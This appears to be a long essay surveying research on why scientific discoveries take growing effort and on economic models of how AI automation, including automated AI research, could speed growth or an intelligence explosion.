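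Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that faulty records caused most of this fall. If a database lists no references for a paper, later papers can't cite those references, so the paper gets the highest possible score of 1. Most of the papers with such records did have references, and the records were more common for older papers. If 10% of old records and 1% of recent ones lacked references, and every other paper scored 0, the average would fall from 0.10 to 0.01, a drop of 90%, without any change in science.

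Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains when they exclude these records. Other researchers have pointed out that longer reference lists also lower scores, because a paper with 50 references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them. The original figure is therefore a poor guide to how much science has changed. The same weaknesses could affect Chu and Evans's finding that papers in large fields are less disruptive, but not their results on citation rankings. Bloom's results aren't based on citations between papers, so this dispute doesn't affect them.

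### Harder ideas without stagnation

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, accepts that ideas get harder to find, but argues in *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* that this alone doesn't mean progress must stall. The equation supports his argument, because growth stays steady as long as research effort rises fast enough. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s, and productivity kept rising.

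Much of that increase came from a growing population and from moving a larger share of people and money into research, and neither can continue forever. If research effort grew by only 1% a year and r stayed at 0.3, technology would eventually grow by 0.3% a year. In this respect, the growing effort needed for each discovery is an argument for AI, because machines could keep total research effort growing when there are too few new researchers to do so.

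How long a speed-up lasts depends on whether research effort keeps growing. Suppose AI raises effort tenfold overnight, and it then stays at that level. If λ is 1, β is 3 and technology was previously growing by 1.5% a year, growth jumps to 15%. It falls to about 10% after one year, 4.6% after five and 2.7% after ten, and is back at 1.5% after 20. By then, technology has reached 2.15 times its starting level, a gain that would have taken 51 years at the old rate.

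An r below 1 doesn't cap the speed of progress, which also depends on how fast research effort grows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power for AI, which accounts for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If research effort grew that fast and r were 0.3, technology would eventually double every year. But with r below 1, progress can't keep accelerating just by feeding on itself in the way described above.

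However, research effort won't grow tenfold a year for long. Genewein and colleagues attribute a factor of 2.5 of that growth to rising investment in hardware, which can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Research also needs more than computing power, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that the steps that are hard to improve limit what AI can add.

### The easy finds come first

The most familiar explanation for why discoveries take increasing effort is that people make the easy ones first. The AI researcher François Chollet built a simple model of this in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He randomly assigned each of 100 possible discoveries a value and an amount of effort needed to make it. Researchers arrived one after another, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and picked the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could make with it. On average, the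 first researcher gained 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet concluded that the value of each researcher's work falls exponentially, so an exponentially growing number of scientists produces only linear progress. He argued that physics had not advanced 50 times as far between 1940 and 1990 as in the previous half-century, and may have advanced less. But his published scores don't show an exponential decline. If they did, a third researcher would have gained about 120 points, half of what the model gave. Chollet also admitted that he had no data for the model's assumptions.

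His claim conflicts less with steady exponential growth than it seems to. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, so progress is exponential if one counts transistors and linear if one counts doublings. Someone who values each doubling equally will see linear progress where an economist sees constant percentage growth. Either way, keeping the same pace takes more and more spending.

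Chollet applied similar reasoning to an AI that researches AI. He assumed that each discovery speeds up the next but is worth less than the last by a constant factor. The total value of the discoveries then approaches a ceiling, and so does the AI's speed. Progress therefore slows towards zero unless someone supplies exponentially more computing power. This result follows from his assumptions, as the levelling-off did in the simplest version of Good's argument, and doesn't establish that real AI research behaves this way. Chollet allowed that progress might be exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available.

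The weakest assumption is that the supply of discoveries is fixed. New tools and theories open up new fields, as the transistor did with software. Chollet replied that such openings become harder to find too, but he offered no evidence beyond the same model. AI would help use up the easy discoveries faster, and by itself that would make fields difficult sooner. AI would relieve the problem only if it also found new fields faster, or new methods that made hard problems easy, as CRISPR did for gene editing.

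### Longer training and larger teams

Every generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. He found that American inventors were getting their first patent later in life and becoming more specialised, and that the average team behind a patent was growing by about 17% per decade.

Longer training explains only a small part of the fall in research productivity. Starting work at 30 instead of 25 shortens a career that ends at 65 by an eighth, which is tiny next to a 41-fold decline. Larger teams could matter more. If teams kept growing by 17% per decade for 75 years, they would be about three times as large, and if each achieved no more than the smaller teams had, output per person would fall to about a third. Other causes would still have to explain most of the decline.

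AI should ease this burden more than it eases any other. Each person has to learn a subject from the beginning, while a company can train a model once and run thousands of copies. One model can also cover several specialties, so research needs fewer meetings between experts who don't understand one another's work. The benefit is large but limited, because once learning and coordination take almost no time, speeding them up further does little for research.

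### Instruments at the edge of the possible

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave a different reason for rising costs. Scientists first study what their existing instruments can reveal. Once they have learned most of that, they need higher energies, lower temperatures or finer detail, and each new level costs more than the last. In 1931, Ernest Lawrence accelerated particles to 80,000 electronvolts with a machine small enough to hold in one hand. The Large Hadron Collider accelerates them to about 85 million times that energy in a ring 27 kilometres long.

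Rescher proposed that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of the total resources spent. Each further step of the same size then requires ten times the cumulative spending of the one before. With constant annual spending, science would complete successive steps after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 years. He expected science to slow as budgets stopped growing, but never to run out of things to discover.

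Particle physics fits this account well, but genetics doesn't, because reading a genome has become far cheaper. Measurements at the frontier may still get more expensive, even though repeating old ones usually gets cheaper. There is also no firm way to compare the value of discoveries from different periods, so Rescher's logarithm is more a plausible rule of thumb than a measured law.

AI could help by designing cheaper instruments and extracting more from their data. If robots also built the instruments, costs could fall a lot. But if each step requires ten times the resources of the last, a tenfold drop in costs would pay for only one extra step.

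### Eroom's law

Drug development combines most of these causes. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010, this number had fallen about 80-fold. They called the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

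Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University estimated that the cost of each approved drug, including the cost of failures, rose from about $180 million in the 1970s to $2.6 billion by the early 2010s, in 2013 dollars. The $2.6 billion figure is controversial because it comes from confidential company data, and an estimate from public accounts put the median at about $1 billion. Nearly half of the $2.6 billion is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, rather than money companies spent, so long trials raise the cost of a drug even when nobody is working on it.

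Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to improve on old ones. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because old drugs stay available and become cheap when their patents expire. This differs from running out of easy discoveries, since it would raise costs even if good new molecules were as easy to find as ever.
- Regulators became more cautious after each safety scandal and rarely relaxed the rules later.
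- Companies added people and projects when profits were high, without much regard for what they gained.
- Companies relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single target in the laboratory.

The last cause is the most relevant to AI. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Testing them became about ten times cheaper, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Even so, the cost of a successful drug kept rising. Several research steps had sped up, but companies were still choosing drugs that failed in people.

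In 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation based on how well laboratory models, such as cells or mice with a version of the disease, predict what happens in patients. They calculated that raising the correlation between results in the model and results in patients by 0.1 could matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. Good models tend to lead to good treatments, after which companies have less reason to keep using those models. Infections are a good example, because a drug that kills bacteria in a mouse often kills them in a person. Here too, the easy discoveries came first, leaving diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the models are poor.

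Drug research productivity later partly recovered. Bloom and colleagues found that it was 11 times lower in 2007 than in 1970, but only 5 times lower in 2014. In 2020, Scannell and other researchers reported that the decline had ended around 2010. They credited, among other things, better information about which genes and proteins cause disease. Eroom's law therefore described a trend that could end, and better knowledge did more to raise productivity than faster screening had.

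AI could contribute most by predicting more accurately which drugs will work in people. But even if every drug that entered trials succeeded, the roughly 13-fold gain would offset only about 33 years of Eroom's law. After that, companies could lower the cost of a drug only by making trials cheaper or shorter.

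## Tasks that resist automation and the growth of the economy

Faster screening of molecules didn't make drugs cheaper, because companies still had to find out which molecules worked in people. Whole economies show a similar pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that the owner of a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but isn't 100 million times as productive. American income per person still grows by about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years.

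Jones explains this by weak links, essential tasks whose low output limits the whole economy however productive the other tasks become. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that radiologists are now more numerous and better paid, because they do more than read scans.

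### How easily one task makes up for another

Suppose a company has two equally important tasks, designing drugs (D) and testing them (T). Economists often combine such tasks with the formula

Y = [½D^((σ−1)/σ) + ½T^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Y is total output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the design term shrinks towards zero as D grows, and T sets a limit on output.

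At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/D + 1/T). If both tasks start at 1, output starts at 1 too. Making design ten times as productive raises output to 2/(0.1 + 1) = 1.82, and making it infinitely productive raises output only to 2. The table gives total output when testing stays at 1:

| σ | Design 10× | Design 100× | Design infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
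| 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Infinite |

At σ = 0.3, the first tenfold improvement in design brings nearly all the benefit, and further improvements in design add little unless testing improves too.

### Infinite software

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, used this kind of formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) to calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and no better at the rest. Let M be the output of the tasks that machines take over and H the output of the others, with weights m and h. Writing ρ for (1−σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1, gives

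Y^(−ρ) = mM^(−ρ) + hH^(−ρ).

In a competitive market, each group of tasks earns a share of income equal to its term's share of this sum. If the first group earns a share s, the second term equals (1 − s)Y^(−ρ). When M becomes infinite, the first term vanishes, and the new output Y′ satisfies Y′^(−ρ) = (1 − s)Y^(−ρ). Therefore

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The next table shows how many times larger output becomes:

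| σ | Software (s = 2%) | A third of the economy | 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so an infinite amount of it would make the country about 2% richer at σ = 0.5, and less than 1% richer at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti chose. The middle column is their rough estimate for all cognitive work. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for tasks someone could do remotely with a computer. Infinite productivity in these tasks would then raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3 (they write 18%) and by 50% at σ = 0.5.

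Charles Jones has since published a similar calculation in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He found that replacing 50% of the economy's inputs would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). This implies a σ of 0.2; at σ = 0.5, the same change would double GDP.

These small gains also depend on holding the output of the remaining tasks fixed, which assumes that the programmers and accountants replaced by AI do no other work. If they moved to the remaining two-thirds of the economy and raised its output by half, total output would grow by 78% at σ = 0.3. Under Amdahl's law, all the time saved on one step goes into the others, so automating the same third gives a 50% gain even when the tasks can't replace one another at all. Programmers may be less productive in jobs such as electrical work, so the true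 gain probably lies between the gain with no movement of workers and the gain with full movement. Jones and Tonetti present the fixed-output calculation as a preliminary exercise, and their full model lets workers and machines move between tasks.

### From automated production to automated research

The full model builds on 2019 work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their model, as Jones and Tonetti describe it, machines take over tasks at a pace the model takes as given. Growth can explode if machines eventually do every task in both production and research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* explains that if automation stops short of that, the sectors that are hard to improve keep growth within bounds.

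Tasks that resist automation can slow the growth of the whole economy through an effect called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, but its players' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts get more expensive compared with factory goods. As goods from fast-improving industries get cheaper, a rising share of spending goes to work that barely improves. Suppose that productivity rises by 10% a year in automated tasks and by 0.5% in the rest. While automated tasks account for half of all income, average productivity growth is 5.25%. Once they have become so cheap that they account for only a tenth, average growth falls to 1.45%, even though productivity in automated tasks still rises by 10% a year.

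Automating more tasks counteracts this by raising the machines' share of income again. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that the two effects can balance, which keeps growth steady while automation is far from complete. This is one possible explanation for 150 years of 2% growth.

Benjamin Jones, who had earlier described the burden of knowledge, applied the same reasoning to research in a 2025 paper. Any research steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. The formula for infinite productivity applies here too, with s now standing for a share of research costs. If AI became infinitely good at steps that account for 80% of those costs, research output would rise fivefold at σ = 0.5 and twofold at σ = 0.3. Either speed-up would fade as discoveries got harder, unless machines kept taking over more of the remaining steps or total research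 effort kept growing.

### Asking ChatGPT how much machines do

Before looking ahead, Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950. In their model, a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. At the moment it switches, the two cost the same, so switching adds nothing to productivity by itself. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. This gives

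productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of income) × (machines' rate of improvement − people's).

The baseline covers productivity growth from people getting better at their tasks and from everything else unrelated to automation. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity grew by 1.2% a year, that the baseline was at most −0.1% a year, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Machines received 35% of income on average, so their faster improvement added at least about 1.3 percentage points a year (35% of 3.6) to productivity growth.

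These figures depend on how quickly machines took over tasks, which no official statistics record. The estimates came from OpenAI's Deep Research, which listed tasks that an industry has always needed and that people could in principle do, such as assembling engines, and then estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. The average estimate of automation in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. By this measure, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

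Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had been used only for the tasks they did in 1950. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. In this account, most past growth came from using machines for more tasks.

The result depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate was half the rate ChatGPT gave, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving almost no automation effect. The result also depends on σ. The share of growth that would be lost without further automation is 57% with σ at 0.1 and 134% with σ at 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that productivity would have fallen. In the first version they released in 2026, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" in their results.

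### Two speeds and three endings

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. They used Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how hard ideas are to find, which implies returns to research effort, r, of one-third.

They ran the model at two speeds. In one, machines everywhere keep outpacing people by 3.6 points a year, as in private business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. For each speed, they considered three ways automation could end:

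- Machines eventually do every task. Growth then explodes.
- People always do the last 3% of tasks. Growth rises for a long time but finally falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.
- The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth may settle down or explode, depending on how strongly ideas and automation feed each other.

If past patterns continue, the model's growth rate barely rises in this century. The figures have changed as Jones and Tonetti revised their estimates. The dates below follow the labels on their charts, and the January growth rates come from slides that Jones presented in February:

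| Version (2026) | Growth in 2040 | Growth in 2060 | Growth in 2080 | Extra income by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 19% |
| March | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 13% |
| May (slides) | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 15% |

The last column compares income per person with what it would be if growth stayed constant. (In the text of the March version, growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, about 15 years later than it appears to in the chart.) The revisions are small compared with the effect of changing σ or the automation rate.

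At this speed, the three endings would produce the same economic statistics for the next 75 years, even though one leads to explosive growth and another always needs people for 3% of tasks. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a February talk by the two economists, puts infinite income about two centuries away even if machines eventually do everything.

The third ending shows how delicate the long-run forecast is. Jones and Tonetti combine the strength of the feedback into one number, Φ. If population grows at a rate n and Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at

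g = Φn/(1 − Φ).

They estimate that Φ is 0.95 if past patterns continue. With population growing by 1% a year, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though only after a very long time. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9%, and a Φ of 1 or more would make growth explosive. Nobody can measure the economy precisely enough to tell these values apart.

If all machines improve as computers did, Φ is about 2 and growth rises much faster. In the March version, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines eventually do every task. The May slides put growth at 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. But this scenario starts with growth of more than 4% a year, which is already twice the historical rate.

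The model also leaves out some of the limits on research described earlier. It assumes that once a machine takes over a task, its productivity at that task rises without end as ideas accumulate, but a five-year follow-up of patients still takes five years. Explosive growth would therefore require machines to do every essential task and to keep getting faster at each one.

### Disputes over the pace and the tasks

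The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts much of this framework but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The difference comes mainly from robots, which the blogger expects to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade. The slower of the two forecasts implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks will resist automation for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten or caring for a confused dementia patient at night. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

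Bayesian Investor fairly points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they can show little about how general-purpose AI affects the pace of automation. The blogger's own evidence is the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete in METR's tests, together with early demonstrations of dexterous robots. But METR's tests mostly involve software, and success in them is weak evidence that AI can do physical work such as wiring a building. Charles Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading slowly more than 20 years after robot cars finished a desert race organized by the US military in 2005.

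The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, but this is overstated. Energy or factory capacity could then become the slowest input, as the blogger expects, and σ would determine how severely that input held back everything else.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey raised different objections to the January version. Jones and Tonetti assume that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. But whoever relieves a bottleneck can earn a great deal, so companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold growth back. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. In its model, machines improve as they gather data, and automation keeps advancing even when tasks can't easily replace one another. Eventually machines do everything, including tasks that are essential and scarce.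 But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee success, as decades of expensive research on Alzheimer's disease show.

Coey also doubts that the idea production function will stay the same. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, discoveries will get harder more slowly than they did in the past. Jones and Tonetti set β, the function's measure of how quickly discoveries get harder, at 3. If AI lowered it to 2 and nothing else changed, r would rise from one-third to one-half and Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for explosive growth even at the slower speed.

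Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow as fast as companies invest in them. The existing model already lets machines replace people at any task where they are cheaper, so this changes the forecast mainly if digital workers gain competence in many tasks at once. He also notes that people often use AI as an aid, while the model assigns each task entirely to a person or a machine. If AI doubled what an electrician could do in a day, it would strengthen a weak link without automating it. Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

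As Bayesian Investor points out, the model also assumes a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti define tasks broadly to allow for new methods, so preparing the soil is the same task whether a farmer uses an ox or a tractor with satellite navigation. When they let people invent new products that need new tasks, the model became more complicated but gave many of the same predictions. However, firms can stop needing a task, such as carrying invoices to the post office once customers receive them electronically. In a weak-link economy, dropping a slow task can be worth more than any improvement to the fast ones.

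Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when capable robots will arrive. In a survey of experts, however, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will exist. Two people who expect the same machines in the same year can still forecast very different growth if one thinks σ is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.75.

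### What the past can reveal about σ

Jones and Tonetti based their choice of σ partly on studies of how easily machines can replace workers in general. A survey of those studies supports an elasticity of about 0.3, and more recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates include firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between tasks themselves should be lower. That makes 0.3 a reasonable choice, but far from the only one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites other models of AI-driven growth that use 0.5 to 0.67, and itself uses 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83. At 0.61, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by 89%, compared with 19% at 0.3.

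The uncertainty is even wider for research, where estimates of how easily computing power can replace researchers range from not at all to so easily that neither is essential.

Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%, although computers are everywhere. When something becomes much cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, σ is probably below 1. But if computing became 100 times cheaper relative to other things and people used it for the same tasks as before, a σ of 0.3 would cut its share of income by a factor of about 25. The share actually fell by less than a third. Either computers took over many new tasks, as the model assumes, or σ is much closer to 1, so we can't tell from the income share alone how far below 1 it is.

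Historical estimates face a deeper problem when firms redesign whole workflows. The economist Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* shows why automating part of a job can bring almost no benefit. Doing one task often makes a person better at related ones. A lawyer who reads the documents in a case argues it better, so software that reads them saves little time if the lawyer still has to read them. Once software can also argue the case, no lawyer needs to read them, and the firm gains from automating both tasks. Trammell concludes, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), that automating the second half of a job should have a much larger effect than automating the first.

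An economist who looked only at the first stage would badly underestimate σ, because the workflow was still designed around a human lawyer. Suppose that reading documents made up half of the firm's costs and that automating it completely raised output by 5%. The infinite-productivity formula then gives a σ of about 0.07, which suggests that legal work has extremely rigid bottlenecks. An economist would have made the same mistake with productivity figures from the first electrified factories, whose owners had not yet changed the layout.

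The bias can also run the other way. Firms first automate tasks that are easy to separate from the rest, so the tasks that remain may be harder to replace or do without than those in the historical record.

Even without Trammell's effect, the weak-link formula makes the last steps of automation the most valuable. At σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in half of the economy doubles output, and extending it from 50% to 90% multiplies output by another five. Both sides should therefore expect the gains so far to be small, whether the remaining tasks will be automated in ten years or never. All past data come from economies in which people still do many of the essential tasks. Firms that have fully automated a workflow would provide better evidence about σ, especially if economists could compare their output before, halfway through and after the change.

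## Whether AI research can outrun its own limits

AI companies are automating their own research, so they may be the first firms to hand a whole workflow to machines. Many of the limits on other sciences are weak in AI research. An experiment is usually a program running on computers, so nobody has to recruit patients or wait for a mouse to age, and the result is often a number that researchers can compare with the last one. A better AI model is also a better researcher, and it can start work on its successor as soon as the company deploys it.

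Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that automation would give a company a large advantage over its rivals, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff work. The paper's many authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics. They estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer would already have enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ.

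Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, meaning algorithms, code and training data, because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip has to be manufactured first. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of chips and people stayed fixed. They write that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow by the same factor. The automated workforce would take 4.2 years to grow 100-fold if efficiency tripled every year, and two years if it rose tenfold every year.

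### Returns to research on AI software

A workforce that grows this way can still face increasingly hard problems. If machines do all the research, progress accelerates only if r, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI, cited by Chan and colleagues, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years.

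The speed of the acceleration depends heavily on where r lies in that range. If machines work perfectly in parallel, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(1−1/r), so A must grow by a factor of 10^(r/(r−1)) for that rate to rise tenfold. This factor is about 130 at r = 1.9 but a million at r = 1.2, and nobody knows whether software can improve a million-fold. If efficiency is initially tripling every year, the tenfold rise takes 1.7 years at r = 1.9 and 4.9 years at r = 1.2.

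The estimates of r are uncertain mainly because nobody outside the companies can see how fast their algorithms improve. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research inputs have tripled every year, and collect several published estimates of efficiency growth. These imply very different values of r:

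| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the main phase of learning from text), small models | 1.5× | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5× | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3× | 1.0 |
| All software | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All software, a 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

The denominator is uncertain too. If research inputs had only doubled each year, the 3× estimate would give an r of 1.6.

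*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a single measure of returns to research, r, conflates efficiency with capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power can do on the tasks AI has mastered, and capability is the share of tasks it has mastered. More efficiency allows more copies of an AI to run, but more copies can't make up for missing capability, just as no number of first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. More capability without more efficiency spreads the same computing power over more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both.

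In this model, people are always needed for some tasks, but growth can explode because the share of tasks that only they can do keeps shrinking. The paper uses a value of 0.61 for σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At that value, unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most 62-fold if people were needed for 20% of tasks, and at most about 370-fold if they were needed for 10%.

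The paper uses past trends to estimate returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations overall, in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training require, so the 49% is not a forecast for real companies.

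### Computing power for experiments

Testing a new algorithm usually means training a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training runs of its products. A million automated researchers would have to compete for the same machines to run their experiments.

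How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. As computing power gets cheaper relative to salaries, companies should shift towards it much more if it can replace researchers than if it can't. When Whitfill and Wu counted computing power directly, they found that σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, was about 2.6. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models that computing power could run, σ was close to zero.

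If σ is 2.6, unlimited AI researchers could produce unlimited progress on a fixed stock of chips. If it is near zero, companies need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, and extra researchers would mostly be waiting to run experiments. The results differ because the largest models have grown so fast. A company with ten times the computing power can run no more full-size experiments than before if its best model also takes ten times as much to train. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

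The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that automated researchers might learn to do it better. But Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past algorithmic progress had helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A company that stopped buying chips would then soon stop progressing, however clever its AI. With T at 100, for example, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

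Cunningham and colleagues offer a more optimistic explanation. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones. They had no reason to look for algorithms that improve smaller models, as a company with a fixed stock of chips would. An experiment could test this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and labour and comparing their progress. It would be expensive, though a company could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of reassigning people.

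### Training time

Training runs are probably the longest unavoidable wait in AI research. The largest runs take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A company can shorten the wait by repeatedly training an existing model further, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training, but nobody has shown how far either approach can go.

The physicist's habit of asking whether a small disturbance grows or dies out is useful here. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies it to AI research with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

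R = (share of a gain that reaches the next model × boost it gives to research) / rate at which research gets harder.

If R is 1.5, a one-unit improvement leads to 1.5 units in the next development cycle and 2.25 in the one after. If R is 0.5, the effect halves each cycle. Adding researchers or chips speeds up progress without necessarily changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that AI research is accelerating itself.

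A gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, however much research a company does. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow at most fourfold in a year. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or raise R.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. He set the scale so that, without any feedback, AI would reach a broadly human level in 24 years, in line with expert surveys, and a far superhuman level 72 years later. The peak values of R below follow from his formulas:

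| Boost to research | Peak R | Years to human level | Further years to far superhuman level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even with feedback far too weak to sustain itself, AI reaches the far superhuman level 22 years earlier. But R eventually falls below 1 in every run, because Burtsev assumed that each approach to AI has a limit and that research gets harder near it. Acceleration then ends unless someone finds a new approach with a higher limit. Burtsev chose all the numbers except the 24 years to illustrate different outcomes, and nobody has measured R for a real company.

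### Data and evaluation

Language models are trained mostly on text from the internet. According to a projection that Chan and colleagues cite, the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies increasingly train models by having them attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Much of AI research fits this method, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Most of biology doesn't, because feedback has to come from slow and noisy experiments.

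A lack of data could therefore slow AI's progress on real-world tasks without slowing AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. Models would keep getting better at writing algorithms and solving mathematical problems but improve much more slowly at tasks such as running a hospital. These gains might spread to other tasks, for example if AI discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, but a steep rise in research agents' scores wouldn't show that this had happened.

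AI may also speed up only the parts of its own development that are easy to check. Under Amdahl's law, the other parts would limit the overall speed. Some processes have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that end unless AI starts improving the harder parts too.

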